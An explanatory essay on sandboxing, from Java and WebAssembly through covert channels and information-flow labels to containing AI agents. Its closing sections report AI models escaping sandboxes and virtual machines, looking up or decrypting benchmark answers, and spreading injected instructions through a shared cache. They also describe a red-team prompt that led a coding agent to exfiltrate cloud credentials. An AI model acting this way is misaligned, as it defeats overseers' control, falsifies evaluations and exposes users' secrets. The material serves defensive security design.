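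Class loaders fetch the code, and the virtual machine records which loader each class came from, so it can distinguish an applet's classes from those on the user's disk. Because each loader has its own set of names, an applet can't replace a system class with its own class of the same name.

Stack inspection decides whether a sensitive operation may go ahead. An applet can't open a file directly, but it can call a system library that does. The library therefore needs to know who is behind the request, and it finds out from the call stack, the list of methods that are still waiting for another to finish. Securing Java's *Access Control and Stack Inspection*, a chapter of a 1999 book, uses the example of an applet that opens a web address whose contents are already in the browser's cache:

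```
newest   system    file library     asks whether it may read the file
         system    address library  has switched on its own privilege
         untrusted applet           asked to open the address
oldest   system    browser          started the applet
```

The search runs through the call stack from the newest entry to the oldest. A system method with its privilege switched on comes before the applet, so the read succeeds. If the applet requests an ordinary file, the library leaves its privilege off, and the search continues to the applet and fails. The privilege ends when the method returns.

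Speed was a strong reason to enforce the trust boundary in software. In *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (1997), Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues counted about 30,000 calls across that boundary per second of processor time in Java programs. They estimated that enforcing it in hardware would have made the programs seven to nine times slower.

### Why Java gave it up

Wallach and colleagues describe the Security Manager, the Java class that made these decisions, as an attempt at a reference monitor. In a kernel, system calls give the monitor a natural place to check requests. Java had no equivalent, so every programmer who wrote a sensitive library method had to remember to call the Security Manager. This was manageable in the first version, which had eight packages of system classes. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), the proposal that disabled the Security Manager, counts over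 1,000 methods that had to check permissions. Over 1,200 others had to raise their own privileges, for example to read the time-zone file on behalf of a program that may not read files. A mistake in any of these methods could let untrusted code escape the sandbox, and in 2012 and 2013 attackers repeatedly used flaws in Java's libraries to take over computers through the browser plug-in.

Stack inspection itself also had a weakness, because it considers only methods that have not yet returned. An applet can supply a file name and return before trusted code opens the file. The applet is then no longer on the stack, so its permissions are not checked, and the trusted code becomes a confused deputy. In *Beyond Stack Inspection*, Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann proposed tracking the flow of information as well as the calls.

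In 1998, Java's developers extended the Security Manager to grant individual permissions to local programs as well as applets. Few people used it. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to phase it out, explains that a developer who wanted to limit only a program's file reads still had to list every other permission it needed. If the program used a library, the developer usually had to grant the library's permissions to the program too. Many developers gave up and granted every permission. The checks were also slow, and they did not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list.

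By then, the sandbox had lost its original purpose, because Oracle had removed the applet plug-in from its Java release in 2018. JDK 24, released in March 2025, permanently disabled the Security Manager, and trying to enable it at start-up now stops the program with an error. Mullan and Buckley advise people to confine Java programs as they would any others, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system mechanisms such as seccomp. Java still has its verifier and its memory safety, but it can no longer deny one part of a program access to files that another part can use.

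### WebAssembly

Like Java, WebAssembly uses portable bytecode that is checked before it runs, but it has no large library of trusted classes. The major browsers adopted it in 2017. A compiler turns code written in C, Rust or another language into a module, and a runtime such as a browser engine translates the module into machine code.

In the basic design, a module has one linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero whose size is a multiple of 65,536 bytes. If the converter has 65,536 bytes and tries to read four bytes at position 65,534, the runtime stops it, whereas masking would have redirected the access. Positions and the offsets added to them are 32-bit numbers, so their sum fits in 33 bits. A runtime on a 64-bit machine can reserve that range of addresses, about 8 gigabytes, and leave everything beyond the module's memory inaccessible. The processor then catches bad accesses,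 so the runtime doesn't have to add a check to every access.

The module's code and its return addresses are outside linear memory, so the module can't overwrite them. A call through a pointer uses a position in a table of functions. The runtime checks that the position exists and that the function there takes and returns the expected types. Within a function, the code consists of nested blocks, loops and conditions, and a branch can go only to the start of an enclosing loop or the end of an enclosing block. The format has no instruction for jumping to a computed address, so it doesn't need the pairs of instructions that Native Client used to make such jumps safe.

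WebAssembly also has no instruction for a system call. A module can affect the outside world only through what its host supplies, mainly functions, memory and tables. To run the converter, the upload server might supply just two functions:

```
read_input(position, length)     copy part of the document into linear memory
write_output(position, length)   append bytes from linear memory to the PDF
```

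WASI, described earlier, is a standard set of such functions. Each host function has to check that the whole range from `position` to `position + length` is inside the module's memory. A host function that opens any file the module names would undo most of the protection. The host also has to limit memory and running time, since the sandbox's rules allow a module to loop forever.

The runtime's compiler is part of the trusted computing base, but Native Client's compiler was not, because a validator checked the finished machine code. A compiler bug fixed in 2023 in Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, produced 35-bit addresses where the standard requires 33-bit ones, so a module could reach past the range that the runtime had reserved. A process sandbox around the runtime limits the damage from such a bug until the operator installs the fix.

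WebAssembly can also be much slower than native code. In 2019, Abhinav Jangda and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts found that a standard set of programs ran on average 45% slower in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome when compiled to WebAssembly. Runtimes have improved since then, so these figures are out of date.

### What can still go wrong inside the module

A bug in a WebAssembly module can still corrupt the module's own data, even though the host is protected. A C program's arrays, heap and much of its stack share the same linear memory, so if the program writes past the end of an array, the runtime allows the write as long as it stays within that memory. Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel showed in 2020 that some old attacks on C programs are easier in WebAssembly, because constants are writable and no inaccessible pages separate the stack from other data.

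A hostile document can therefore still change the converter's data. It can't inject new machine code or alter a return address, but it might change the stored position of a function in the table and make the converter call another function of the same type. Even then, it can only do what the two host functions allow, such as producing a misleading PDF. The operator should still start a fresh instance for each upload, as with any other sandbox.

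### RLBox in Firefox

Firefox uses WebAssembly to confine parts of the browser itself. It handles web pages with many third-party C and C++ libraries, and a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of the process that displays the page. RLBox, a framework developed by university researchers and Mozilla, puts individual libraries in sandboxes. Mozilla compiles a library to WebAssembly, translates the result back into C, and compiles that into Firefox. These steps add WebAssembly's memory and call checks to the library, which Firefox can then run without a WebAssembly runtime.

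Firefox must also check what the library returns. If a sandboxed image decoder reports a picture's width as minus one, and the browser uses that number to decide how much memory to set aside, the browser corrupts its own memory even though the decoder never left its sandbox. RLBox marks every value from the library as tainted, and Firefox won't compile until a programmer has written code to check the value. If the library could change the data during the check, RLBox copies it first, which avoids the time-of-check problem.

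Firefox first shipped RLBox in 2020, for Graphite, a library that arranges the letters of complex scripts. By early 2022, it also confined libraries for spell-checking, audio files, XML and compressed fonts. Shravan Narayan and colleagues, who introduced RLBox in a 2020 paper, reported modest overheads and only a minor effect on page load times. A confined library runs more slowly, but it does only a small part of the work on a page. The main burden is on programmers, who have to convert each call to the library and decide what counts as a valid result. Mozilla considers the method unsuitable for some components, such as those that are highly speed-sensitive or share a lot of memory with the rest of the browser.

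### JavaScript isolates

JavaScript engines can also keep programs apart within one process. In V8, the engine in Chrome and Node.js, an isolate is a separate instance of the engine with its own memory for objects. Code in one isolate can't hold a reference to an object in another. Cloudflare's Workers service runs programs from many customers this way. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds, much faster than a microVM, and needs a few megabytes of memory.

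These isolates all depend on V8, which compiles JavaScript to machine code while the program runs. If V8 makes a wrong assumption about a value's type, the compiled code can read or write outside its objects. An attacker who exploits such a bug can reach other customers' data in the same process. Cloudflare therefore puts a process sandbox around V8 and separates some customers into different processes. It must also defend against Spectre, a class of attacks that infer the contents of memory from the processor's timing.

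Google has added a form of software fault isolation to V8 as well. The V8 sandbox is designed for the case where an attacker can already corrupt JavaScript objects. It replaces most of the pointers in those objects with offsets into one large region of memory, so that an attacker who corrupts them can't easily reach memory outside that region. In 2024, Google said the sandbox slowed typical programs by about 1%.

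Some tools sound like isolates but provide much weaker separation. The Node.js `vm` module gives a script its own global variables, but its documentation warns against using it for untrusted code. The script shares memory with the rest of the program, so any object the program passes in may give the script access to the program's own functions. The `vm2` package was meant to wrap every such object in a protective layer, but researchers kept finding gaps, and in 2023 its maintainer announced he was discontinuing it.

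### Why restricted Python keeps failing

Python programmers have tried the same approach since the 1990s, usually by running untrusted code in the ordinary interpreter after removing dangerous functions, such as the one that opens files. Python's own version, a module called `rexec`, became insecure when the language's class system changed. The developers disabled it in 2003 and removed it in 2008.

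Removing a function's name fails to contain untrusted code because the function still exists and code can reach it in other ways. Python is designed to let programs examine themselves, so a number or a piece of text has a reference to its type, the type has references to related types, and functions have references to the modules that define them. By following such references, a program can get from a harmless value to the hidden functions. A capability system confines code by letting it use only what its references lead to, but in ordinary Python those references lead to almost everything.

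Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, spent several years on a sandbox called `pysandbox` that blocked these paths one at a time. By the time he abandoned it in 2013, its protections had disabled so much that a program couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, yet people were still finding ways out. The interpreter is also a large C program with bugs, any of which might give an attacker control of the process. Stinner concluded that people should run Python inside an external sandbox.

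### Small interpreters for model-written code

Language models have created new demand for such sandboxes. An agent that needs to total a column of invoices can write ten lines of Python, but starting a virtual machine may take longer than running the code. Developers now use two main methods, both of which avoid restricting the ordinary interpreter from within.

One way to contain untrusted code is to compile its interpreter to WebAssembly. Pyodide does this with the standard Python interpreter, so it can run many existing packages. But Pyodide normally lets Python code call the JavaScript around it, and the program is then only as confined as that JavaScript. Willison (2026) instead runs MicroPython, a smaller interpreter written for microcontrollers, in Wasmtime. A flaw in MicroPython then exposes only its linear memory and the functions the host has supplied. He reports that GPT-5.5 has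 so far failed to break out, which is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

The other method is to write a new interpreter without the dangerous features. Monty, from the company Pydantic, implements a subset of Python in Rust. Code running in it can't access files or the network unless the host provides a function for doing so. Monty also limits running time, memory and recursion depth, and these limits appeared to work when Willison had Claude Code test them. Monty is new, and its boundary depends on its own code being correct. Willison has also compiled it to WebAssembly, which adds a second boundary around it. Missing language features that would annoy a human programmer matter less when a model writes the code, because the model can read the error message and rewrite its short script.

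The JavaScript runtime Deno lets the person starting a program list the files it may read or write and the network hosts it may contact. Node.js has had a similar permission system since 2023, but according to Willison it can only switch network access on or off as a whole. The Node.js documentation says the system doesn't protect against malicious code. Deno's future is uncertain because Cloudflare is acquiring it and its developers plan to support the runtime for only one more year.

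These interpreters suit calculations on data the host supplies. They can't run a compiler, install ordinary Linux packages or start a test server, so an agent that does general programming still needs a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox.

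## Can a sandbox stop information from leaking out?

A small interpreter with no network function can total a column of invoices without being able to send them to anyone. But it must return an answer, and the program it runs can hide information about the invoices in that answer. The mechanisms described so far mainly control which files and addresses a program can reach. Sabelfeld and Myers point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003) that access control restricts which programs may read data but not what they do with it afterwards.

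### The confinement problem

Suppose a law firm runs the document converter on confidential contracts but doesn't trust the vendor that wrote it. The converter has to read the contracts, but the firm wants nothing about them to reach the vendor. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general case, in which a service works on a customer's data and the customer wants to stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. Unlike a garbled PDF, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence for a complaint.

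Lampson listed seven ways a service could leak and sorted the channels into three kinds:

| Kind of channel | What it is | How the converter could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | anything the service can write and an unconfined program can read, then or later | it saves text from a contract in a file that the vendor's update program reads |
| Legitimate | an output that the service's owner is supposed to receive | it encodes text in the page counts that appear on the vendor's bill |
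| Covert | something not meant to carry information at all | it alternates between heavy work and idling, and another of the vendor's programs measures how fast the machine runs |

Some storage channels are hard to recognise. On many systems of the time, nobody could open a file for writing while another program was reading it. A confined program with permission only to read a file could still send one bit by opening it or not, and another program could receive the bit by trying to open the file for writing. Lampson proposed letting the confined program continue with a private copy, so that the other program could not detect whether the file was being read. AI agents have since found other channels, including a package service that several sandboxes shared and, in September 2026, a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns host names into addresses.

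Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (the Orange Book), counts both storage channels and timing channels as covert. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that these channels are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. For example, a disk gets slower when two programs use it, and a patch can't prevent this.

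### Lampson's rules

Lampson began by requiring that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. The upload server's operator meets this requirement by starting a new process for each document.

The simplest rule after that is total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other program. Lampson considered it sufficient but "quite impractical", because it rules out system calls. Without them, the converter could not read a contract or return a PDF. Even a program that makes no deliberate calls makes the operating system do work, such as moving the program's memory to disk, and other programs may detect the delay.

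A more useful rule lets the program call others as long as each one is either confined too or trusted not to leak. Linux can confine the called programs, because any program started under seccomp or Landlock inherits the restrictions. Nobody can confine the kernel, so the customer has to trust it, and its developers have to find and block every channel it offers. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

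For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, which means the customer decides what goes into them. The vendor could publish its prices, let the firm calculate its own bill, and turn down the job if it disagreed with the bill. He compared this to an ordinary purchase order. To mask timing, the operator could hold every finished PDF until exactly one minute after the upload. Nobody could then tell a two-second conversion from a fifty-second one, but every customer would wait a minute, and any job that needed longer would fail. The operator would also have to reserve a fixed share of the processor and disk for each job, even when the job didn't use it.

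Security researcher Steven Lipner responded to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels carried a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Designers would have to give a program a virtual clock that advanced only with its own activity. Lipner was unsure that even this would work, since users also have a sense of time outside the system.

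### What a slow channel can carry

Lampson mentioned a cheaper alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry data. The time needed to leak something is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate:

| Rate | A 256-bit key | A one-megabyte contract | A terabyte of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 2.5 years | 2.5 million years |
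| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 93 days | about 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours | about 2,500 years |
| 100 million bits per second (an ordinary network connection) | 2.6 microseconds | 0.08 seconds | 22 hours |

The first three rates are the thresholds in the Orange Book's guideline. It calls rates above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the day ran at about that speed, and a system that leaks information that fast can hardly be called secure. It considers channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing them could be very expensive. It recommends that, where possible, the system be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that an administrator can detect a serious leak.

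Rate limits therefore protect large collections of data, such as a customer database or the weights of a large language model, but they don't protect keys. A 56-bit key for the government's encryption standard at the time would have leaked in under a minute at the "acceptable" rate. A firm that replaces a 256-bit key every hour would need to keep the channel below 0.07 bits per second, and somewhat lower in practice, because an attacker who has most of a key can guess the rest. A more reliable approach is to keep the key out of the sandbox and have a broker use it on the program's behalf.

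The figures for larger files also apply only if the attacker wants the whole file. A hijacked converter can search a contract for the purchase price and send only that, which takes about 30 bits for a price of up to a billion dollars.

### Spectre

Timing channels used to reveal only computations that a program had carried out, so developers could concentrate on protecting code that handled secrets, mainly encryption. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, put at risk any data in a program's memory, including data the program wasn't using.

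Spectre exploits speculative execution, which processors use to save time. When a program checks whether a position lies inside an array, the answer may depend on a number that takes several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. The processor predicts the answer and continues with the next instructions. If the prediction is wrong, it discards their results. However, those instructions may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and the processor does not undo this. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that an attacker can make these instructions read a secret before their results are discarded, leaving a trace in the cache that depends on the secret's value. The attacker can then recover the secret by timing later reads, because cached data is faster to read. In one demonstration, a JavaScript program read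 data from the memory of the browser process running it.

Language runtimes use software checks to keep programs in one process apart, but speculative execution can run past a check before its result is known. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) describe how Google's V8 team tried to defend its JavaScript engine against such attacks. They found that untrusted code could read all the memory in its own address space. They concluded that these weaknesses "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" on the hardware of the time, and they knew of no comprehensive software fix.

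Browser makers tried three defences, which Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, compare:

- They made the clocks available to web pages less precise, with steps of 20 microseconds or even a millisecond. Attackers can amplify small timing differences or build other clocks, and honest applications lose a feature they need.
- They changed JavaScript compilers to restrict what code could do speculatively. This slowed some workloads by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack kept appearing.
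- They assumed that a page could read everything in its own process, and moved other sites' data to different processes. Chrome chose this approach.

Putting each site in its own process had been planned before Spectre as a defence against ordinary browser bugs, and it took almost 450,000 lines of code. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each was smaller, so total memory use grew by only 9% to 13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Going back to an earlier page slowed more, taking 28% longer among the faster loads. With sites in separate processes, Chrome could restore its precise clocks and remove the compiler defences.

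Site isolation came first to desktop computers. Chrome 77 extended it to Android, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, but only for sites where users log in. Firefox began a similar rollout in 2021. A Mozilla engineer argued that only the operating system's separation of processes could protect well enough against such attacks (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021).

Site isolation still has gaps. A page can include images and scripts from other sites, which then enter the page's process. Different subdomains of one site can also share a process. Reis and colleagues rely on the operating system and hardware to stop attacks between processes, and Kocher and colleagues warn that Spectre undermines process separation too.

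For the upload server, this means a WebAssembly sandbox around the image decoder can stop the decoder from overwriting an access key in the same process, but may not stop it from reading the key, so the operator should keep the key in another process.

### Labels on data

Closing channels one at a time works only if somebody finds them all. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data by sensitivity and gives a suitable label to everything computed from that data.

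Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the rules for combining labels. In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a label is a set of these categories:

```
              {medical, financial, criminal}

{medical, financial}  {medical, criminal}  {financial, criminal}

      {medical}          {financial}          {criminal}

                            { }
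```

Information may flow from one label to another only if the second includes every category in the first. A medical record can go into a file labelled `{medical, financial}` but not into one labelled `{financial}`. If a program combines a medical record with an invoice, the result gets the smallest label that covers both, which is `{medical, financial}`. A set of labels is called a lattice if any two have a smallest label above both and a largest one below both. To check a flow, the system only has to combine the labels of all the inputs and compare the result with the destination's label. Any sequence of allowed steps is also allowed.

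A program can also leak without copying anything:

```
watermark = on
if the contract mentions a merger:
    watermark = off
```

The program copies no text from the contract into `watermark`, but anyone who sees the watermark learns whether the contract mentions a merger. Denning calls this an implicit flow. A monitor that checks each assignment as it happens can catch the flow when the program turns the watermark off. If the contract doesn't mention a merger, the program skips the assignment inside the `if`, so the monitor has nothing to check, but the watermark still reveals that the contract doesn't mention one.

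A compiler can handle this better than a monitor because it can examine both branches. In 1977, Dorothy and Peter Denning described such a compiler check in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* and offered it as a solution to the confinement problem. Checking in advance also removes a subtler leak. If a monitor records each refused operation and the vendor can read the record, the converter can send the vendor a message by breaking the rules at chosen moments.

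Denning's model covers storage and legitimate channels, but not covert channels such as the load on the machine. It can be more flexible than Lampson's requirement that a service keep nothing between calls. With labels, the converter could save its font settings for the next job, provided they didn't depend on the contract.

### Noninterference

Labels need a definition of what they are supposed to achieve. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied one, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. In symbols, group *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if, for every sequence of commands *w* and every user *u* in *G′*:

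```
[[w]]u  =  [[P_G(w)]]u

w           any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it
[[w]]u      what user u sees after the system has run w
P_G(w)      the same sequence with every command from group G deleted
```

In the upload server example, *G* can be customer 41 and *G′* customer 42. Customer 41 interferes with customer 42 if, for any possible day's commands, deleting customer 41's commands and running the rest from the same starting state would change what customer 42 sees. For example, customer 41's document might fill the shared disk and make customer 42's conversion fail. Deleting customer 41's commands would remove the error, so the server does not satisfy noninterference, even though neither customer can read the other's files.

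Sabelfeld and Myers describe the usual test for leaks in a single program, which compares two runs that differ only in their secret input. If an observer of the public output can tell the runs apart, the program leaks.

The definition covers only what users can see in the model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may also get information by means outside the system, but they don't try to describe those means. If the model includes the contents of a PDF but not when it arrives, a server can satisfy the definition and still leak information through timing. seL4's confidentiality proof establishes a form of noninterference, so it has the same limit.

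### HiStar and Flume

Operating-system researchers have applied labels to whole processes, so that programmers don't have to rewrite their software in a special language. In 2006, Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues presented HiStar, a new operating system whose small kernel checks labels on everything it manages. In 2007, Maxwell Krohn and colleagues presented Flume, which adds labels to Linux. A Flume process requests access to files and other processes through a trusted monitor, which compares the labels.

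In either system, the law firm could create a category called `firm`, put it on its contracts, and run the converter like this:

```
contract                          {firm}
network                           { }
converter, before it starts       { }
converter adds firm to its label  {firm}     it may now read the contract
converter writes the PDF          {firm}     allowed, and the PDF has the label too
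converter contacts the vendor     refused, because { } does not include firm
```

The converter can't read the contract until it adds `firm` to its label. Once it does, it loses access to the network, as does any program it passes the text to. The converter has to request the change itself. Denning had noticed that automatic label changes can leak information, because another program may find that it has lost access to a file and infer something from that.

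The firm created the category, so it can give a chosen program the right to remove it, for example to email the finished PDF to a client, but the converter doesn't have this right. HiStar used a similar arrangement for a virus scanner, which has to read all of a user's private files but has no reason to send them anywhere. Neither HiStar nor Flume closes every timing channel, and neither came into general use. Flume also keeps the whole Linux kernel in the trusted computing base.

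### Label creep and declassification

Labels tend to accumulate. If the converter reads a contract labelled `{firm}` and then a price list labelled `{billing}`, everything it writes from then on needs both labels, even an error message that depends on neither document. Programs that read its log also acquire both labels. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep, and judge that it makes run-time label tracking too restrictive for general use, because results end up with more sensitive labels than their users need. A compiler can be more precise, since it can prove that the code after an `if` doesn't depend on which branch ran. Starting a fresh process for each document also keeps labels from carrying over between jobs.

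Many ordinary programs also have to release information that depends on a secret. A password check must reveal whether a guess was right, even to a stranger. For a four-digit code, each wrong guess rules out one of 10,000 possibilities, so the program violates noninterference even though it does what its users want. Sabelfeld and Myers give password checking as an example in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, along with information purchase and spreadsheet calculations.

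Deliberately removing a label is called declassification, and the program that does it is part of the trusted computing base. Labels reduce the amount of code that must be trusted, since the converter and its libraries can remain untrusted, but somebody has to decide what the declassifier may release. Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to leave trusted programs unrestricted, and wanted a precise policy for each. Some recent designs for AI agents label the results of tool calls and require the same decision.

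Suppose the firm lets a declassifier send the vendor only the page count of each job, for billing. If the converter can produce anything from 1 to 1,024 pages, for instance by adding blank ones, each count can carry ten bits, and 26 jobs are enough to leak a 256-bit key. The firm could instead agree to a flat price per document, so that the converter has no number to choose.

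## What is different when a model chooses the actions?

The document converter runs the same program every time, so its operator can trace a few test runs and then write a policy. An agent has no such fixed program. If a user asks it to turn a folder of reports into PDFs, the model picks each command after seeing the result of the last one, and it may pick different commands for the same folder tomorrow.

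Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of running agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic writes that training and other safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. A sandbox limits the damage, for an agent just as for a converter. If the policy makes a directory read-only, the kernel blocks writes to it, whether the command came from a programmer, an attacker or a language model. Agents still read files, open network connections and start processes, so Anthropic favours mature tools such as hypervisors and system-call filters. But several assumptions behind the converter's policy don't hold for an agent.

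| | Document converter | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel refuses a write outside the permitted directories | yes | yes |
| Code in the sandbox can't read a key that stays outside | yes | yes |
| The operator can list the needed permissions in advance | yes, after some trial and error | only roughly |
| A hostile document needs a software bug to take control | yes | no, an ordinary sentence can be enough |
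| Most of what the program can affect is on one machine | yes | no, much of it is in outside services |
| A refusal ends the attempt | usually | often not |

### Permissions that nobody can list in advance

When OpenAI's engineers built a Windows sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent, they considered AppContainer, a Windows feature that limits an app to the permissions its developer declares in its package. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that his team liked AppContainer because the operating system enforces it, but found it "the wrong shape for the problem". It suits apps whose developers know exactly what the app needs, whereas Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever else the model decides to use. Permissions covering all of these would come close to everything the user can do, leaving AppContainer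 little to restrict.

The team also considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that needs no such list. It gives the agent a fresh desktop, but Codex has to work with the user's own project and tools. OpenAI eventually built its own sandbox from other Windows features.

Without a list of needs, designers set limits by location instead of by task. Codex's default policy lets commands write in the project folder and read almost anything the user can read, but blocks network access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that reading rights are broad because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings all over the machine. The company acknowledges that files containing access keys may stay readable as a result. The default falls well short of least privilege because it has to fit nearly every job a developer might assign, which gives the agent far more access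 than it needs on most of them.

Recording a test run doesn't solve the problem either. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and three similar systems. People extend these agents with "skills", most of which are written instructions. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context (the text the model receives on each turn), so a list of permissions from one run may be wrong for the next. Pirch and colleagues propose attaching permissions to each skill, so that a weather skill, for example, could not read private email. This works for narrow skills but doesn't help much with a request such as "make the tests pass".

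### Text that becomes instructions

As with the hostile report, any text an agent reads can act as an instruction. A coding agent can get such text from code repositories, proposed changes, the history of past changes, files of standing instructions for agents, and replies from MCP servers, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Checking the tool that fetches the text isn't enough. Anthropic's engineers note that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still deliver a file containing malicious instructions to the model.

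An operating system keeps programs apart even when a user chains them together in one script. They can't read one another's memory, and they exchange data only through explicit channels such as pipes. Pirch and colleagues found no such separation in the four agents they studied. All four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, so a web page fetched in the second step can influence the command the agent writes in the ninth. The researchers suggest running each tool call in a fresh context that contains only the data it needs, with labels recording where each piece came from. HiStar and Flume did something similar with processes and files.

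An injected instruction can also outlast the session. Many agents save notes, and an instruction that gets into them comes back whenever the agent loads them. Starting a new virtual machine for each task doesn't remove the instruction if the operator copies the old notes into it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, lists recovery from this kind of lasting corruption among the less developed parts of the field.

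Agents can also pass instructions to one another. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discusses a case from OpenAI's training and evaluation runs that year. Agents in separate sandboxes left messages for each other in a shared package cache, and the messages changed what the recipients did. Green describes the text that hijacks an agent and the agent that carries it to the next one as "the two halves of a worm". He warns that email, Slack or shared documents could take the place of the package cache. Separate sandboxes wouldn't stop the text from spreading this way if the owners had deliberately given their agents access to those services.

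### One user's authority across many services

Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy with authority from two sources, whereas a personal agent may have authority over a dozen services. According to Pirch and colleagues, people give OpenClaw-style agents credentials for their online accounts and use the agents for tasks as serious as configuring services and trading shares. Anyone who hijacks such an agent can use all these accounts without stealing a password.

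Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, a guide by the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives email as the standard example, because an email account receives messages from strangers, holds private information and can send messages out. A sandbox on the user's computer can block the mail service or allow it. If it allows the service, the connection is encrypted, so the kernel cannot distinguish the reply the user asked for from a copy of a confidential contract.

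Even a narrow permission may leave out a necessary condition. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which booking function it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource, which sandboxing controls, from what it may do with that resource, which needs separate rules.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss harm that comes from their order. An agent might read a contract, look up a contact and send a message. Each step is normal for an office assistant, but together they may amount to a leak. Jing and colleagues describe several recent benchmarks for such sequences and conclude that a security check has to cover the whole series of calls and results.

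### Another route when the first one is blocked

If the converter can't open a font, it uses a substitute or stops. An agent reads the error message and tries something else, which is a large part of why people find agents useful. In a harmless example, Willison asked Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's cloud, to test a tool that starts small virtual machines. The agent's environment was a virtual machine that couldn't start others. The agent noticed that GitHub's test machines could, so it set up a temporary job there, ran its tests and collected the results. It did this without breaking out of its sandbox, because its existing permission to change a project on GitHub also let it run code on GitHub's machines.

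Anthropic's engineers report that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. The engineers add that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task can find the same gaps an attacker would look for, even if it isn't trying to cause harm.

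Limits that depend on cooperation therefore don't work well for agents. In an early version of the Windows sandbox, Wiesen's team blocked the network partly by setting environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address. Many developer tools use these settings, but a program can ignore them and connect directly. Wiesen calls the method "advisory" and notes that plenty of well-intentioned software would have bypassed it too. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the system's firewall blocks that account's outgoing traffic.

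Even an enforced boundary may not hold if the agent is good at finding flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine. The tester had suspected that it would, and writes that the frequency and manner of its escapes "removed all doubt". The tester concluded that an ordinary virtual machine exposes too much code to contain such a model, and that even a display adds a possible way out. This supports the case for virtual machine monitors with few devices, such as Firecracker, though it doesn't show how well they would contain the same model.

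### Three sources of risk and a pasted prompt

Anthropic's engineers divide the risks by where the harmful action starts:

- **User misuse.** Someone tells the agent to do something harmful, either on purpose or because they don't understand the command.
- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.
- **External attackers.** Somebody attacks through the files, tools or network connections the agent uses, either by prompt injection or by conventional hacking.

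An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed how these can overlap. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt was routine set-up, but one step asked the agent to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

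An outsider planned the attack, a user launched it, and the model followed the user's instructions. Anthropic's defences inside the model are meant to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, so they had nothing to detect. The engineers note that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. They conclude that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

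That conclusion is slightly too strong in principle. Developers could train a model to refuse to send credentials to unfamiliar addresses no matter who asks, and the attack failed in one of the 25 runs. But legitimate work sometimes involves uploading a secret, and nobody would rely on a defence that failed 96% of the time. The result also shows the risk of giving an agent broad read access. Under a default policy like Codex's, the agent could still have read the credentials, and only the network block would have kept them on the machine.

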